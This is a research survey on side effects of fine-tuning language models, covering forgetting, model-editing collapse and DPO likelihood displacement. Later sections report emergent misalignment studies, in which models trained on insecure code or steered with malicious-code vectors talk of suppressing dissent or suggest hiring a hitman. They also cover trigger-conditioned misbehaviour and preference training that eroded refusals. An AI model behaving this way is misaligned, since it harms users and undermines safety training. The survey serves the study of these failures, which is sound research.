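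Shao and colleagues argue that training brings out habits the model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in about 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. After training, even with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its solutions. The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the shift to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a response's probability. This limit happens to favor responses the model already gives often.

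The figures suggest that the habit is only part of the explanation. If the accuracy of each kind of solution had stayed the same, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have added

0.25 × (60.9 − 28.0) ≈ 8 points

which is well short of 21.4. Solutions of at least one kind must also have become more accurate.

Memorization of the test may explain part of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a comparison in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. On problems the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

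Format may matter too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores much lower when questions are in the official chat format, and that training mostly restores the score it had without that format. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Under all three explanations, though, the model had most of what it needed before training.

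This also explains why the results don't carry over well to other models. Random rewards brought little or no gain to Llama and OLMo 2 models, and one-example training often failed on them too. When Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on the sail problem, its MATH500 score rose from 40.8% to only 45.8%, though training on the 1,209 problems did no better. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that one-example training worked for subjects the model was already good at and hardly at all for difficult logic puzzles. A carefully chosen example was not consistently better than a random one.

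Two experiments suggest that the example acts mainly as a cue. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome depended strongly on whether the string came with a general instruction to solve a math problem, even though there was no problem to solve. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one math problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects did better than any natural one. The artificial problem's advantage is harder to reconcile with the idea that the choice of example hardly matters.

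Sun and colleagues' texts had the most side effects when the model assigned them low probability. Supervised training can push the model toward a given text however improbable it is, but reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes itself, so it needs a problem the model can already solve at least sometimes. One of Wang and colleagues' problems was so hard that the model almost never earned a reward, and training on it produced a gain of only 9 points.

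Existing behavior probably matters for safety training as well. Researchers have weakened models' refusal of harmful requests by training them on very little data. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), fine-tuning on a database task mixed with 100 harmful examples made a model less safe, but then training it on one safe example restored its earlier level of safety without reducing its accuracy on the task. One example is unlikely to teach a model from scratch which requests to refuse, so the harmful fine-tuning probably suppressed the model's ability to do this rather than erasing it.

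### One example without any change to the weights

Researchers can also use a single example to find a steering vector, a list of numbers that they add to a model's activations while it runs. This shows whether one narrow example contains enough information to pick out a much broader behavior. The result is not a side effect of fine-tuning, because the model's weights stay the same.

Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, tested this on Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a programming model. The training prompt asked for a simple web server. For each of four pieces of malicious code, Dunefsky used gradient descent to adjust a vector until the model was more likely to continue with that code. The model then answered eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, 150 to 200 times each, and another model scored the responses.

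All four vectors made harmful answers far more likely. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the steered model used the word "suppress" in between 3 and 19 of 100 responses, depending on the vector, and "surveil" in between 2 and 27. Neither word appeared without steering. The method also needed a second "helper" vector, which had much less effect on its own on most questions. The exception was a question about gender roles, where the model used the word "nurturing" in 26 of 100 responses with the helper vector alone, so the malicious code does not fully explain that change.

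The four vectors pointed in related but clearly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.22 and 0.37. Random vectors of 5,120 numbers, the length used here, would typically have a similarity of about 0.014. A vector trained on a violent reply to an ordinary question had a similarity of only 0.08 to 0.11 with the other four. The model therefore doesn't seem to have a single direction for bad behavior that training on any bad example would produce.

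With one of the vectors, moderate steering produced general talk of suppressing dissent, while strong steering produced code and references to hacking. Dunefsky speculates that at moderate strength only the general badness of the code fits a question about ruling the world, and that stronger steering overrides the question. Less obviously malicious code did not seem to have the broad effect, at least in this model.

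Fine-tuning on one piece of bad code may not have the same effect. A commenter involved in the original research on emergent misalignment noted that fine-tuning had needed a varied dataset to produce it. With only one example, the model can memorize the response to that prompt. A single vector has far less room for memorization, so a general change may be the easiest way for it to produce the code. Dunefsky largely agreed with the commenter.

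## What does learning a new example make a model forget?

Researchers knew about forgetting decades before they fine-tuned language models. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1 until it got all of them right, then trained it only on the 17 sums that contain a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the second, to 1% within ten, and to zero within 15. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but only gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's sudden loss catastrophic interference.

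French attributes forgetting to the shared weights that also let a network generalize. While old and new examples are mixed in training, a step that raises the loss on an old example also makes that example's next gradient larger, and a later step corrects the damage. Once the old examples are no longer in the training data, nothing corrects the steps that conflict with them.

The obvious way to reduce forgetting is to mix some earlier examples into the new data, which is called rehearsal or replay. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), combining approximate replay with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities cut forgetting more than sevenfold, and the model still learned the new task equally well. Broad earlier training also helps. French describes experiments in which interference disappeared after a network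 had trained on random samples from a highly regular subject, because new examples then resembled old ones. Language models have already had broad training when fine-tuning starts, but they still lose some answers.

### Forecasting which answers a correction will break

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, studied what a model forgets after a single correction. They collected questions that BART0 and FLAN-T5 models, with 0.4 to 3 billion weights, answered incorrectly. For each question, they trained a fresh copy of the model on the right answer alone, usually for 30 steps. They then tested the copy on 3,600 examples of tasks from its earlier training. Their goal was to predict which of these examples the corrected model would now get wrong, without running it on them.

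A single correction lowered BART0's accuracy on the earlier examples by 8% on average, but FLAN-T5's by less than 0.15%. In one case, FLAN-T5 learned the answer to a multiple-choice question about evaluation research and then wrongly answered that two unrelated questions about losing weight were not duplicates. Training lowered the scores for "duplicates" and "not" by more than 3 on the evaluation question, where neither word was a plausible answer. About a tenth of that drop carried over to the weight-loss example, where "duplicates" fell from −2.23 to −2.63 and "not" fell from −2.30 to −2.56, leaving "not" with the higher score.

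Jin and Ren built one forecaster around this transfer of scores. It estimates how similar two examples are, uses the similarity to scale the score changes on the corrected example, and adds the result to the earlier example's scores. If a wrong token then has the highest score, it predicts that the model will forget the earlier example. The other forecaster doesn't use scores. It represents each example as a vector and converts the dot product of two vectors into a probability of forgetting, adjusting for how often other corrections made the model forget the earlier example. The baseline uses only that frequency.

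The table shows their F1 scores, which reach 100 only if a forecaster flags every forgotten example and no others.

| Forecaster | BART0, all weights trained | FLAN-T5 (0.8 billion), all weights trained | FLAN-T5 (3 billion), LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency only | 55.8 | 48.4 | 41.4 |
| Score-based | 57.2 | 40.9 | 31.4 |
| Vector-based | 67.2 | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The score-based forecaster's predictions are easier to explain, but it beat the baseline only on BART0. For the FLAN-T5 models in the table, even the vector-based forecaster beat the baseline by no more than about 3 points, so most of its success came from predicting that easily forgotten examples would be forgotten again. On BART0, its F1 score fell from 75 to 50 when the corrections came from unfamiliar tasks, compared with 46 for the baseline on those tasks.

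The forecasts were still useful for choosing which examples to replay. After a series of corrections, BART0 lost 9.3% of its earlier accuracy without replay and 5.8% with random replay. Replaying the examples that the vector-based forecaster flagged reduced the loss to 1.6%.

### Forgetting is close to low rank

In a later paper, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) looked for patterns across whole tasks. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight OLMo model separately on each of 85 tasks and measured how much its log perplexity (average loss per token) rose on 141,876 documents from its original training data.

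The result is a table with a row for each new task and a column for each old document. If the table had rank one, two lists of numbers would be enough to fill it in:

forgetting of document *j* after task *i* ≈ (damage done by task *i*) × (fragility of document *j*)

This formula explained more than half of the variation, and a sum of three such products explained at least 69%. A developer can therefore fine-tune on a new task, measure forgetting on 30 old examples, and estimate forgetting on the rest from the pattern in earlier tasks. For an instruction-tuned OLMo model, this method had an F1 score of 58.2 for predicting which correct answers the model would lose, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. However, adding a number for the task to a number for the example scored 55.8, so the finer pattern again improved predictions only a little.

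The pattern was also more complex in newer models. In a comparison on 19 tasks, three products explained more than 88% of the variation for Pythia and MPT, about 75% for OLMo-7B, and about 65% for OLMo 2.

Neither text similarity nor gradient similarity had a correlation above 0.1 with forgetting. This counts against the gradient account, although its formula describes one small step and was unlikely to hold over training on a whole task. A developer therefore can't find the documents at risk just by looking for those that resemble the new data.

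### When one edit breaks the whole model

The most severe damage from a single fact came from model editing, which calculates a weight change to replace a fact instead of training on examples. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used ROME, a method that changes one layer, to teach the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The edited model could no longer write coherent text. Single edits from a standard set of invented facts caused collapse in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2 7B.

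Yang and colleagues measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences after each edit because running every benchmark each time would have taken too long. They counted any perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. The worst edit to GPT-2 XL raised perplexity from 68 to about 180,000, and the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 45% to zero.

In most of the facts that broke the two GPT models, the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traced the failures to an inconsistency in ROME's official code and to the unusual activations of a text's first token, and found that a simple fix prevented them. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) released new code to stop sudden collapses during a series of edits. The collapses are therefore evidence about one editing formula, and only weak evidence that an ordinary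 training example could cause a collapse.

Editors have since become much more stable. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that the methods that stay stable over long series of edits all normalize their updates using running statistics, and that removing this step causes immediate collapse. With *FisherEdit* (2026), perplexity rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. Two rival editors noticeably reduced the model's ability to write code and answer science questions. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) lists general capabilities as one of the four criteria researchers typically consider, separate from the effect on unrelated facts.

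### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

Since 2025, researchers have debated what determines how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained many copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. At similar accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained on supervised examples lost much more. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's output distribution had moved on the new task, measured by the KL divergence:

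KL = average over new prompts of Σ p_before(*y*) × log[p_before(*y*) ÷ p_after(*y*)]

The sum covers all possible responses *y*. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. In the image network, measures of how much the weights or activations had changed explained only 34% to 58%.

Reinforcement learning moves the distribution less because it trains on responses the model already gives. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with 40% probability, another with 10%, and wrong answers otherwise. Rewarding correct answers moves these probabilities toward 80% and 20%, which keeps their ratio. Supervised examples that always use the rarer answer move them toward 0% and 100%. The divergence from the new distribution to the old, the direction used in Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, is then log 2 ≈ 0.69 for the rewarded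 model and log 10 ≈ 2.3 for the supervised one.

If this explanation is right, supervised training on suitable data should also cause little forgetting. In the image network, training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence led to even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, got a similar result with jigsaw puzzles, which their 3-billion-weight vision-language model could not solve before training. The table also shows the model's accuracy at locating objects in pictures, a skill it already had.

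| Training | Jigsaw accuracy (%) | Object location accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66 | 88.4 |
| Supervised, answers only | 53 | 6.1 |
| Supervised, reasoning written by GPT-4o | 70 | 74.2 |
| Supervised, correct responses from the reinforcement-trained model | 70 | 84.6 |

The three supervised runs used the same method and differed mainly in their data and number of steps, so the data probably explains most of the difference in their results. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that training on responses collected once from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but collecting new responses at the start of each pass through the data reduced it.

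Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, dispute that reinforcement learning is inherently safe from forgetting. They argue that earlier tests used old datasets, which the models may have seen before, or a single task such as jigsaws. When they trained vision-language models on five recent tasks, one after another, reinforcement learning also caused substantial forgetting. They prove that the KL divergence on the old tasks limits how much performance on those tasks can fall. The divergence on the new task is a good substitute only when old and new prompts are similar, so it may be a poor guide to side effects on unrelated prompts.

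Other results are mixed. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting in robot-control models trained on one task after another with reinforcement learning, and much more with supervised training. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly, and that divergence from the original model did not fully predict forgetting on its own. According to *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores fall as this divergence grows, though less in larger models. All these comparisons use whole datasets, not single examples.

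### Lost knowledge or lost access?

A model may still retain knowledge even when it answers wrongly. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, measured how long a network took to relearn its old examples. French reports that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned the material very quickly, although later work found cases where the loss was more severe.

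Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) revived the idea in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, arguing that fine-tuning often disrupts a model's ability to apply its knowledge to a task but leaves the knowledge intact. Freezing the bottom layers during training substantially reduced the problem. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) locates the disruption in the first few tokens of the response and suggests that retraining only the output layers can repair it.

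In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new biographies that overlapped only with B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined as fine-tuning continued. The fine-tuning data never included A, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse. When the new biographies overlapped with both sets, recall of A and B declined slowly from the start.

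Experiments on a smaller model helped explain the difference. The new facts all had answers in the same half of the vocabulary, so learning them shifted the activations for every fact toward that half. When performance on A was lowest, most facts in A still had the right answer ranked first within their own half. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the shared shift interfered with them, and further training reversed it. But changes specific to each old fact kept accumulating and caused the lasting loss. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts, so some of the apparent forgetting there was also a failure to retrieve facts the model still stored.

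### Losing a behavior and gaining a new one

Some apparent forgetting occurs because the model uses a newly learned answer format on other tasks. After training on jigsaw answers alone, Zhang and colleagues' model often answered object-location questions with a bare list of numbers, the format of a jigsaw solution, instead of labeled coordinates. The benchmark counted these answers as lost ability, but they don't show whether the model could still find the objects.

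Tests for forgetting can also miss a new behavior entirely. If one token in a thousand becomes ten times less probable and the rest stay the same, a perplexity of 10.83 rises only to 10.85. A model could give harmful answers to a few kinds of question without a noticeable change in its perplexity or benchmark scores.

A test for a new behavior can also miss forgetting. Domingues and colleagues exclude incoherent responses when they measure misalignment, so they would score almost none of a collapsed model's responses. Their matched controls address a different problem by helping to show that emergent misalignment is more than forgetting.

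A test meant to catch side effects can fail to measure damage to a model's general abilities. Editing researchers measure "locality" by checking whether answers to a sample of unrelated questions stay the same. One of Yang and colleagues' edits to GPT-2 XL, which changed a product's manufacturer from Apple to Microsoft, got a perfect locality score, but the edited model had a perplexity of 6,275 and an accuracy of 55%, close to chance, on a two-choice test of physical common sense. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, scored zero on locality but left perplexity and common-sense accuracy almost unchanged.

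## What does a preference pair change besides the preference?

Training on a preference pair can make a model less likely to give the preferred response. The usual loss compares the two responses only with each other, so training can reduce the loss by moving probability to a third response that isn't in the data.

### A loss that rewards only the gap

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a widely used way to train on preference pairs. The older approach trains a separate reward model to score responses and then applies reinforcement learning. DPO adjusts the language model directly, with the loss

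loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺) ÷ p_ref(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) ÷ p_ref(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. p is the probability the current model gives a response, and p_ref is the probability a reference model gives it, usually the same model before preference training. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, often 0.1, that scales the gap.

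Suppose the preferred and rejected responses each start with a probability of 20%, which makes the loss 0.69. If training moves them to 30% and 3%, respectively, the loss falls to 0.58. It also falls to 0.58 if training moves them to 10% and 1%, because only their ratio matters. In the second case, the total probability of all other responses rises from 60% to 89%, and the loss does not control which of them gain.

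Several research groups had noticed that preferred responses often lose probability during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

### Training on a single pair

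Earlier explanations were limited model capacity, large datasets or overlap between long responses. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt with one-token answers. In a talk also called *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin (2025) quotes a prompt that asks whether the model would say that doing bad things is sometimes necessary to achieve important goals. After brief supervised training on such prompts, the researchers ran 100 DPO steps on a single pair for each model. They repeated this with ten different prompts and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

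The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" at first, then other forms of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
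| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Mostly forms of "no", occasionally "yes" or "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Forms of "sure"; in single runs "Maybe", "No" or "Never" |

Most of this displacement was harmless, since the model only switched to a lowercase "yes" or one with a leading space. The exception was OLMo-1B when trained to prefer "No" to "Never". By step 5, the probability of "Yes" had risen by about 40 percentage points on average, and "Yes" was among the three fastest-rising tokens in all eight stable runs. By step 25, almost all the probability had moved to other forms of "no". The reversal was temporary, but ordinary training uses each pair only once or a few times, so it is closer to step 5 than to step 100.

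### How the opposite answer can gain

A language model's last layer produces a vector for the text so far, called the hidden embedding. The model also stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector and the hidden embedding. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

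Suppose the vectors have only two entries, the first of which is larger for more negative answers. If "No" is (2, 1) and "Never" is (3, 0), the hidden embedding moves in the direction

(2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1)

and the scores change in proportion to these dot products:

| Token | Vector | Dot product with (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 |

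Training on a pair that prefers "No" to "Never" makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both. The two negative answers have so much in common that subtracting "Never" from "No" removes most of what makes "No" a refusal.

Razin and colleagues prove that a preferred one-token answer would never lose probability if only the token vectors could change, so such a loss requires the hidden embedding to move. In all three models, the difference vectors they measured had a larger component perpendicular to the preferred token's vector than along it. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular component had length 3.14 and the parallel component 0.16. Gemma still rarely switched to "yes" in the main experiment, so this geometry makes a reversal possible but not certain.

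The proofs assume that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, which ignores the layers that prompts share in a real model. But the prompts still share token vectors, so training on one pair can lower the probability of the preferred answer to a different prompt, even when the two pairs don't contradict each other.

### Scoring pairs before training

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

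CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

S⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score is high when the two responses produce similar hidden embeddings, especially when S⁻ extends further in the shared direction. Calculating the score requires running the model once over each pair, but no training.

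The researchers divided preference datasets by CHES score and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs. On the UltraFeedback dataset, ranking the groups by score exactly matched ranking them by how much probability the preferred responses lost. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred responses gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which had earlier been suggested as a predictor, did not predict displacement. These results are for groups of pairs, not single pairs.

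The score also depends on length and tends to be higher when the preferred response is shorter than the rejected one. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length 1, a 100-token preferred response and a 150-token rejected one would score 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000. Swapping the labels would give 150 × 100 − 150² = −7,500. Real embeddings are not identical, but in Llama-3-8B more than 99% of the dot products between embeddings from the two responses were positive, so length has a similar effect. In one of Gemma's highest-scoring pairs, the preferred response was a 268-token hair-braiding tutorial and the rejected response was a 564-token one. In one of Llama's lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred response was a full recipe for crab bisque and the rejected response was a 16-token reply without a recipe.

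### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

Razin and colleagues got their most worrying result from safety training. They took about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and generated two responses to each prompt with each model. They used a judge model to identify refusals, which they labeled as preferred over compliance, and a reward model to rank pairs in which both responses refused or both complied. Because the models already refused most of these requests, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

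After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on unsafe prompts that the models had not trained on. For example, Llama had twice refused to write an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training to prefer one refusal over the other.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. They also tested an extra loss term that directly rewards the preferred response, and a separate dataset that paired one human-labeled refusal with one harmful response for each prompt.

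| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred responses, Gemma | Change, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with extra loss term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the extra term |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering prevented the loss of refusals even though the preferred responses still became much less probable. Displacement alone is therefore a poor measure of harm, because the harm depends on whether the probability moves to other refusals or to compliance. The filtered set also had only about 18 pairs, so training took far fewer steps. Shorter training could explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they increased.

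Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two harmful responses. Pairs of one refusal and one harmful response tended to have lower CHES scores.

### The squeezing effect on five words

Ren and Sutherland explain where probability goes by looking at the downward push on the rejected response. Suppose a model has only five ways to complete "The sky is". One step that pushes a word down, with a learning rate of 1, changes the scores as follows:

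- the rejected word's score changes by its probability minus 1
- every other word's score rises by that word's own probability

The most probable word thus gets the largest increase. Converting the new scores back into probabilities gives this result for two different rejected words:

| Word | Before (%) | After pushing down "green" (%) | After pushing down "blue" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 60.0 | 70.5 | 46.4 |
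| clear | 20.0 | 15.7 | 28.2 |
| gray | 12.0 | 8.7 | 15.6 |
| dark | 7.0 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| green | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Pushing down "green", which had a probability below 1%, raised the probability of "blue" by more than ten percentage points. Most of that gain came from reasonable words such as "clear" and "gray". When "blue", the model's most likely word, was pushed down, every other word became more likely. Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple model that the most likely of the remaining words always gains probability. They also find that the other words generally lose more when the rejected word was unlikely to begin with.

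A preference pair also pushes the preferred response up. If both responses were single words in the same position, the terms that depend on probability would cancel, leaving a push of +1 on the preferred word and −1 on the rejected one. Longer responses soon diverge, so the two pushes act after different words and cancel only partly.

After Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs, every response they tracked became less probable, including rephrased versions of the preferred one. They also tracked the model's top choice for each token, given the preceding words of the preferred response. The total log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised training had raised the log-probability of the preferred response only from −130 to −90. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of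 probability may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

Their remedy is to train on both responses as supervised examples before DPO, so that the rejected response is no longer improbable when DPO lowers its probability. This made the model slightly worse before DPO. But after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of the ordinarily trained model in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%.

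Squeezing alone does not explain the lost refusals. The models in that experiment had written both responses in each pair, so they probably did not give the rejected ones very low probability. The human-labeled pairs, whose responses came from other models, caused no displacement, although the researchers used a lower learning rate for them. Similarity between the two responses therefore seems to matter separately from how unlikely the rejected one is.

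### Features that happen to differ

A preference pair records which response is better, but not why. If the preferred response is long and correct and agrees with the user, one update can make all three qualities more likely. DPO's update is proportional to the gradient that raises the preferred response's probability minus the gradient that raises the rejected response's probability. The effects of features common to both responses tend to cancel, but any difference between them can affect the update, whether or not it influenced the person who chose.

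Small imbalances can add up across a dataset. Suppose the preferred response agrees with the user more than the rejected one does in 60% of pairs and less in the other 40%. If each pair has an equal effect, the net push toward agreement is that of 20 pairs in every 100. In a dataset the size of the one for Olmo 3 Instruct, that would be about 52,000 pairs, even if every individual choice were defensible. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model agreed with users too much.

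Researchers can look for such preferences in a reward model, which learns from the same kind of pairs. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) splits a reward model's activations into features and uses GPT-4o to describe the texts that activate each one. One feature associated with human preference responds to structured, analytical writing about calculations or programming, and another to privacy and respectful communication. The first could also be active for a neatly presented wrong answer, in which case the reward model would partly be rewarding presentation. However, the features do not show which training pairs produced them, and their descriptions are GPT-4o's interpretations.

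### When displacement matters, and what reduces it

Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved how well models follow general instructions, so displacement there is probably benign in many cases. An open-ended request has many good answers, and replacing one with another does little harm. Displacement is riskier in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning, and notes that only a few responses to such problems are correct.

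Later work has confirmed displacement in other settings. *ACPO* (2026) tracked it in vision-language models, where the likelihood of the preferred response rose briefly, then fell markedly after about 1,000 steps. *SPS* (2026) extends the squeezing argument from single tokens to whole responses in reinforcement learning. Ren describes a related "lazy likelihood displacement" in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that also makes some responses less likely.

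Researchers agree less about the cause of squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes it to rejected responses that are too easy to tell apart from the preferred ones. DPO makes smaller updates as the gap between the two responses grows, but the paper argues that these updates can still push the rejected response down too strongly. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead attributes squeezing to the loss leaving out responses outside the pair, and adds a term that keeps the pair's total probability from changing.

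These diagnoses lead to different fixes. An earlier method, DPO-Positive, penalizes any fall in the preferred response's probability, while *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the downward push on the rejected response according to the pair's current probabilities. Weakening that push may hurt generalization. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that the push had no clear effect on behavior close to the training data but did shape behavior further away later in training. The paper suggests that the push may help DPO generalize better than supervised fine-tuning.

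Discarding risky pairs may also waste useful data, since Razin and colleagues' filter removed 95% of their pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) proposes MixDPO, which keeps difficult pairs but changes how the model trains on them. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, it outperformed both DPO-Positive and DPO with an extra term for the preferred response. But UltraFeedback is a general instruction dataset, so the comparison doesn't show whether pairs of near-identical refusals would be safe to keep.

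## How can narrow bad examples make a model misbehave broadly?

Fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow subject can make a language model give harmful answers on many others. Researchers first reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in February 2025, and they still disagree about its cause. Training may strengthen a harmful persona the model has already learned, a broad change may be easier to learn than a narrow one, or the new behavior may spread to prompts that resemble the training data.

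### The insecure-code experiment

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) described the effect, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026, *Nature*) extended the work. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw, with no warning or comment. In one example, the code copies a file as requested but then gives every user of the computer full access to the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of its answers to similar requests.

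The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. When a user complained about a husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman. GPT-4o scored each answer for alignment and coherence, with the same cut-offs that Domingues and colleagues later used. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

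The 20% figure probably overstates how common such answers are. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team picked the eight questions after seeing that they brought out interesting behavior. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Both figures describe the effect of a whole dataset, and the examples in such data do not all carry equal weight.

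### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with several others.

| Comparison | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code in response to the same 6,000 requests | No similar misalignment | Any fine-tuning on code has this effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for instance for teaching | No similar misalignment | Insecure code has this effect in any context |
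| Training to comply with harmful requests | More compliance, but not the same broad misalignment | The effect is only a loss of refusals |
| Number sequences from a model told to be evil | Misaligned answers, mainly to questions in a similar format | Only code has this effect |
| Insecure code tied to a trigger, such as a particular word | Misaligned answers only when the trigger is present | Training damages the model in every context |

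The insecure-code model also still refused most openly harmful requests, which is further evidence that the effect differs from a loss of refusals. The examples probably also need to be varied, as the commenter on Dunefsky's steering experiment noted.

The teaching comparison is the most informative, because the code was the same. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intent the examples imply, which is malicious when an assistant secretly gives people unsafe code but not when it supplies the code on request. The request may also have a simpler effect. A model asked for insecure code probably gives it a higher probability before training, so its error is smaller and training changes the weights less.

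In the number experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned another copy on the resulting 14,927 sequences, many of which included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model gave misaligned answers most often when the test question began with a list of numbers and asked for a short list of words in reply. Format also mattered for the models trained on insecure code. Asking them to answer in a Python template raised the misalignment rate of every model, including some that had seemed unaffected.

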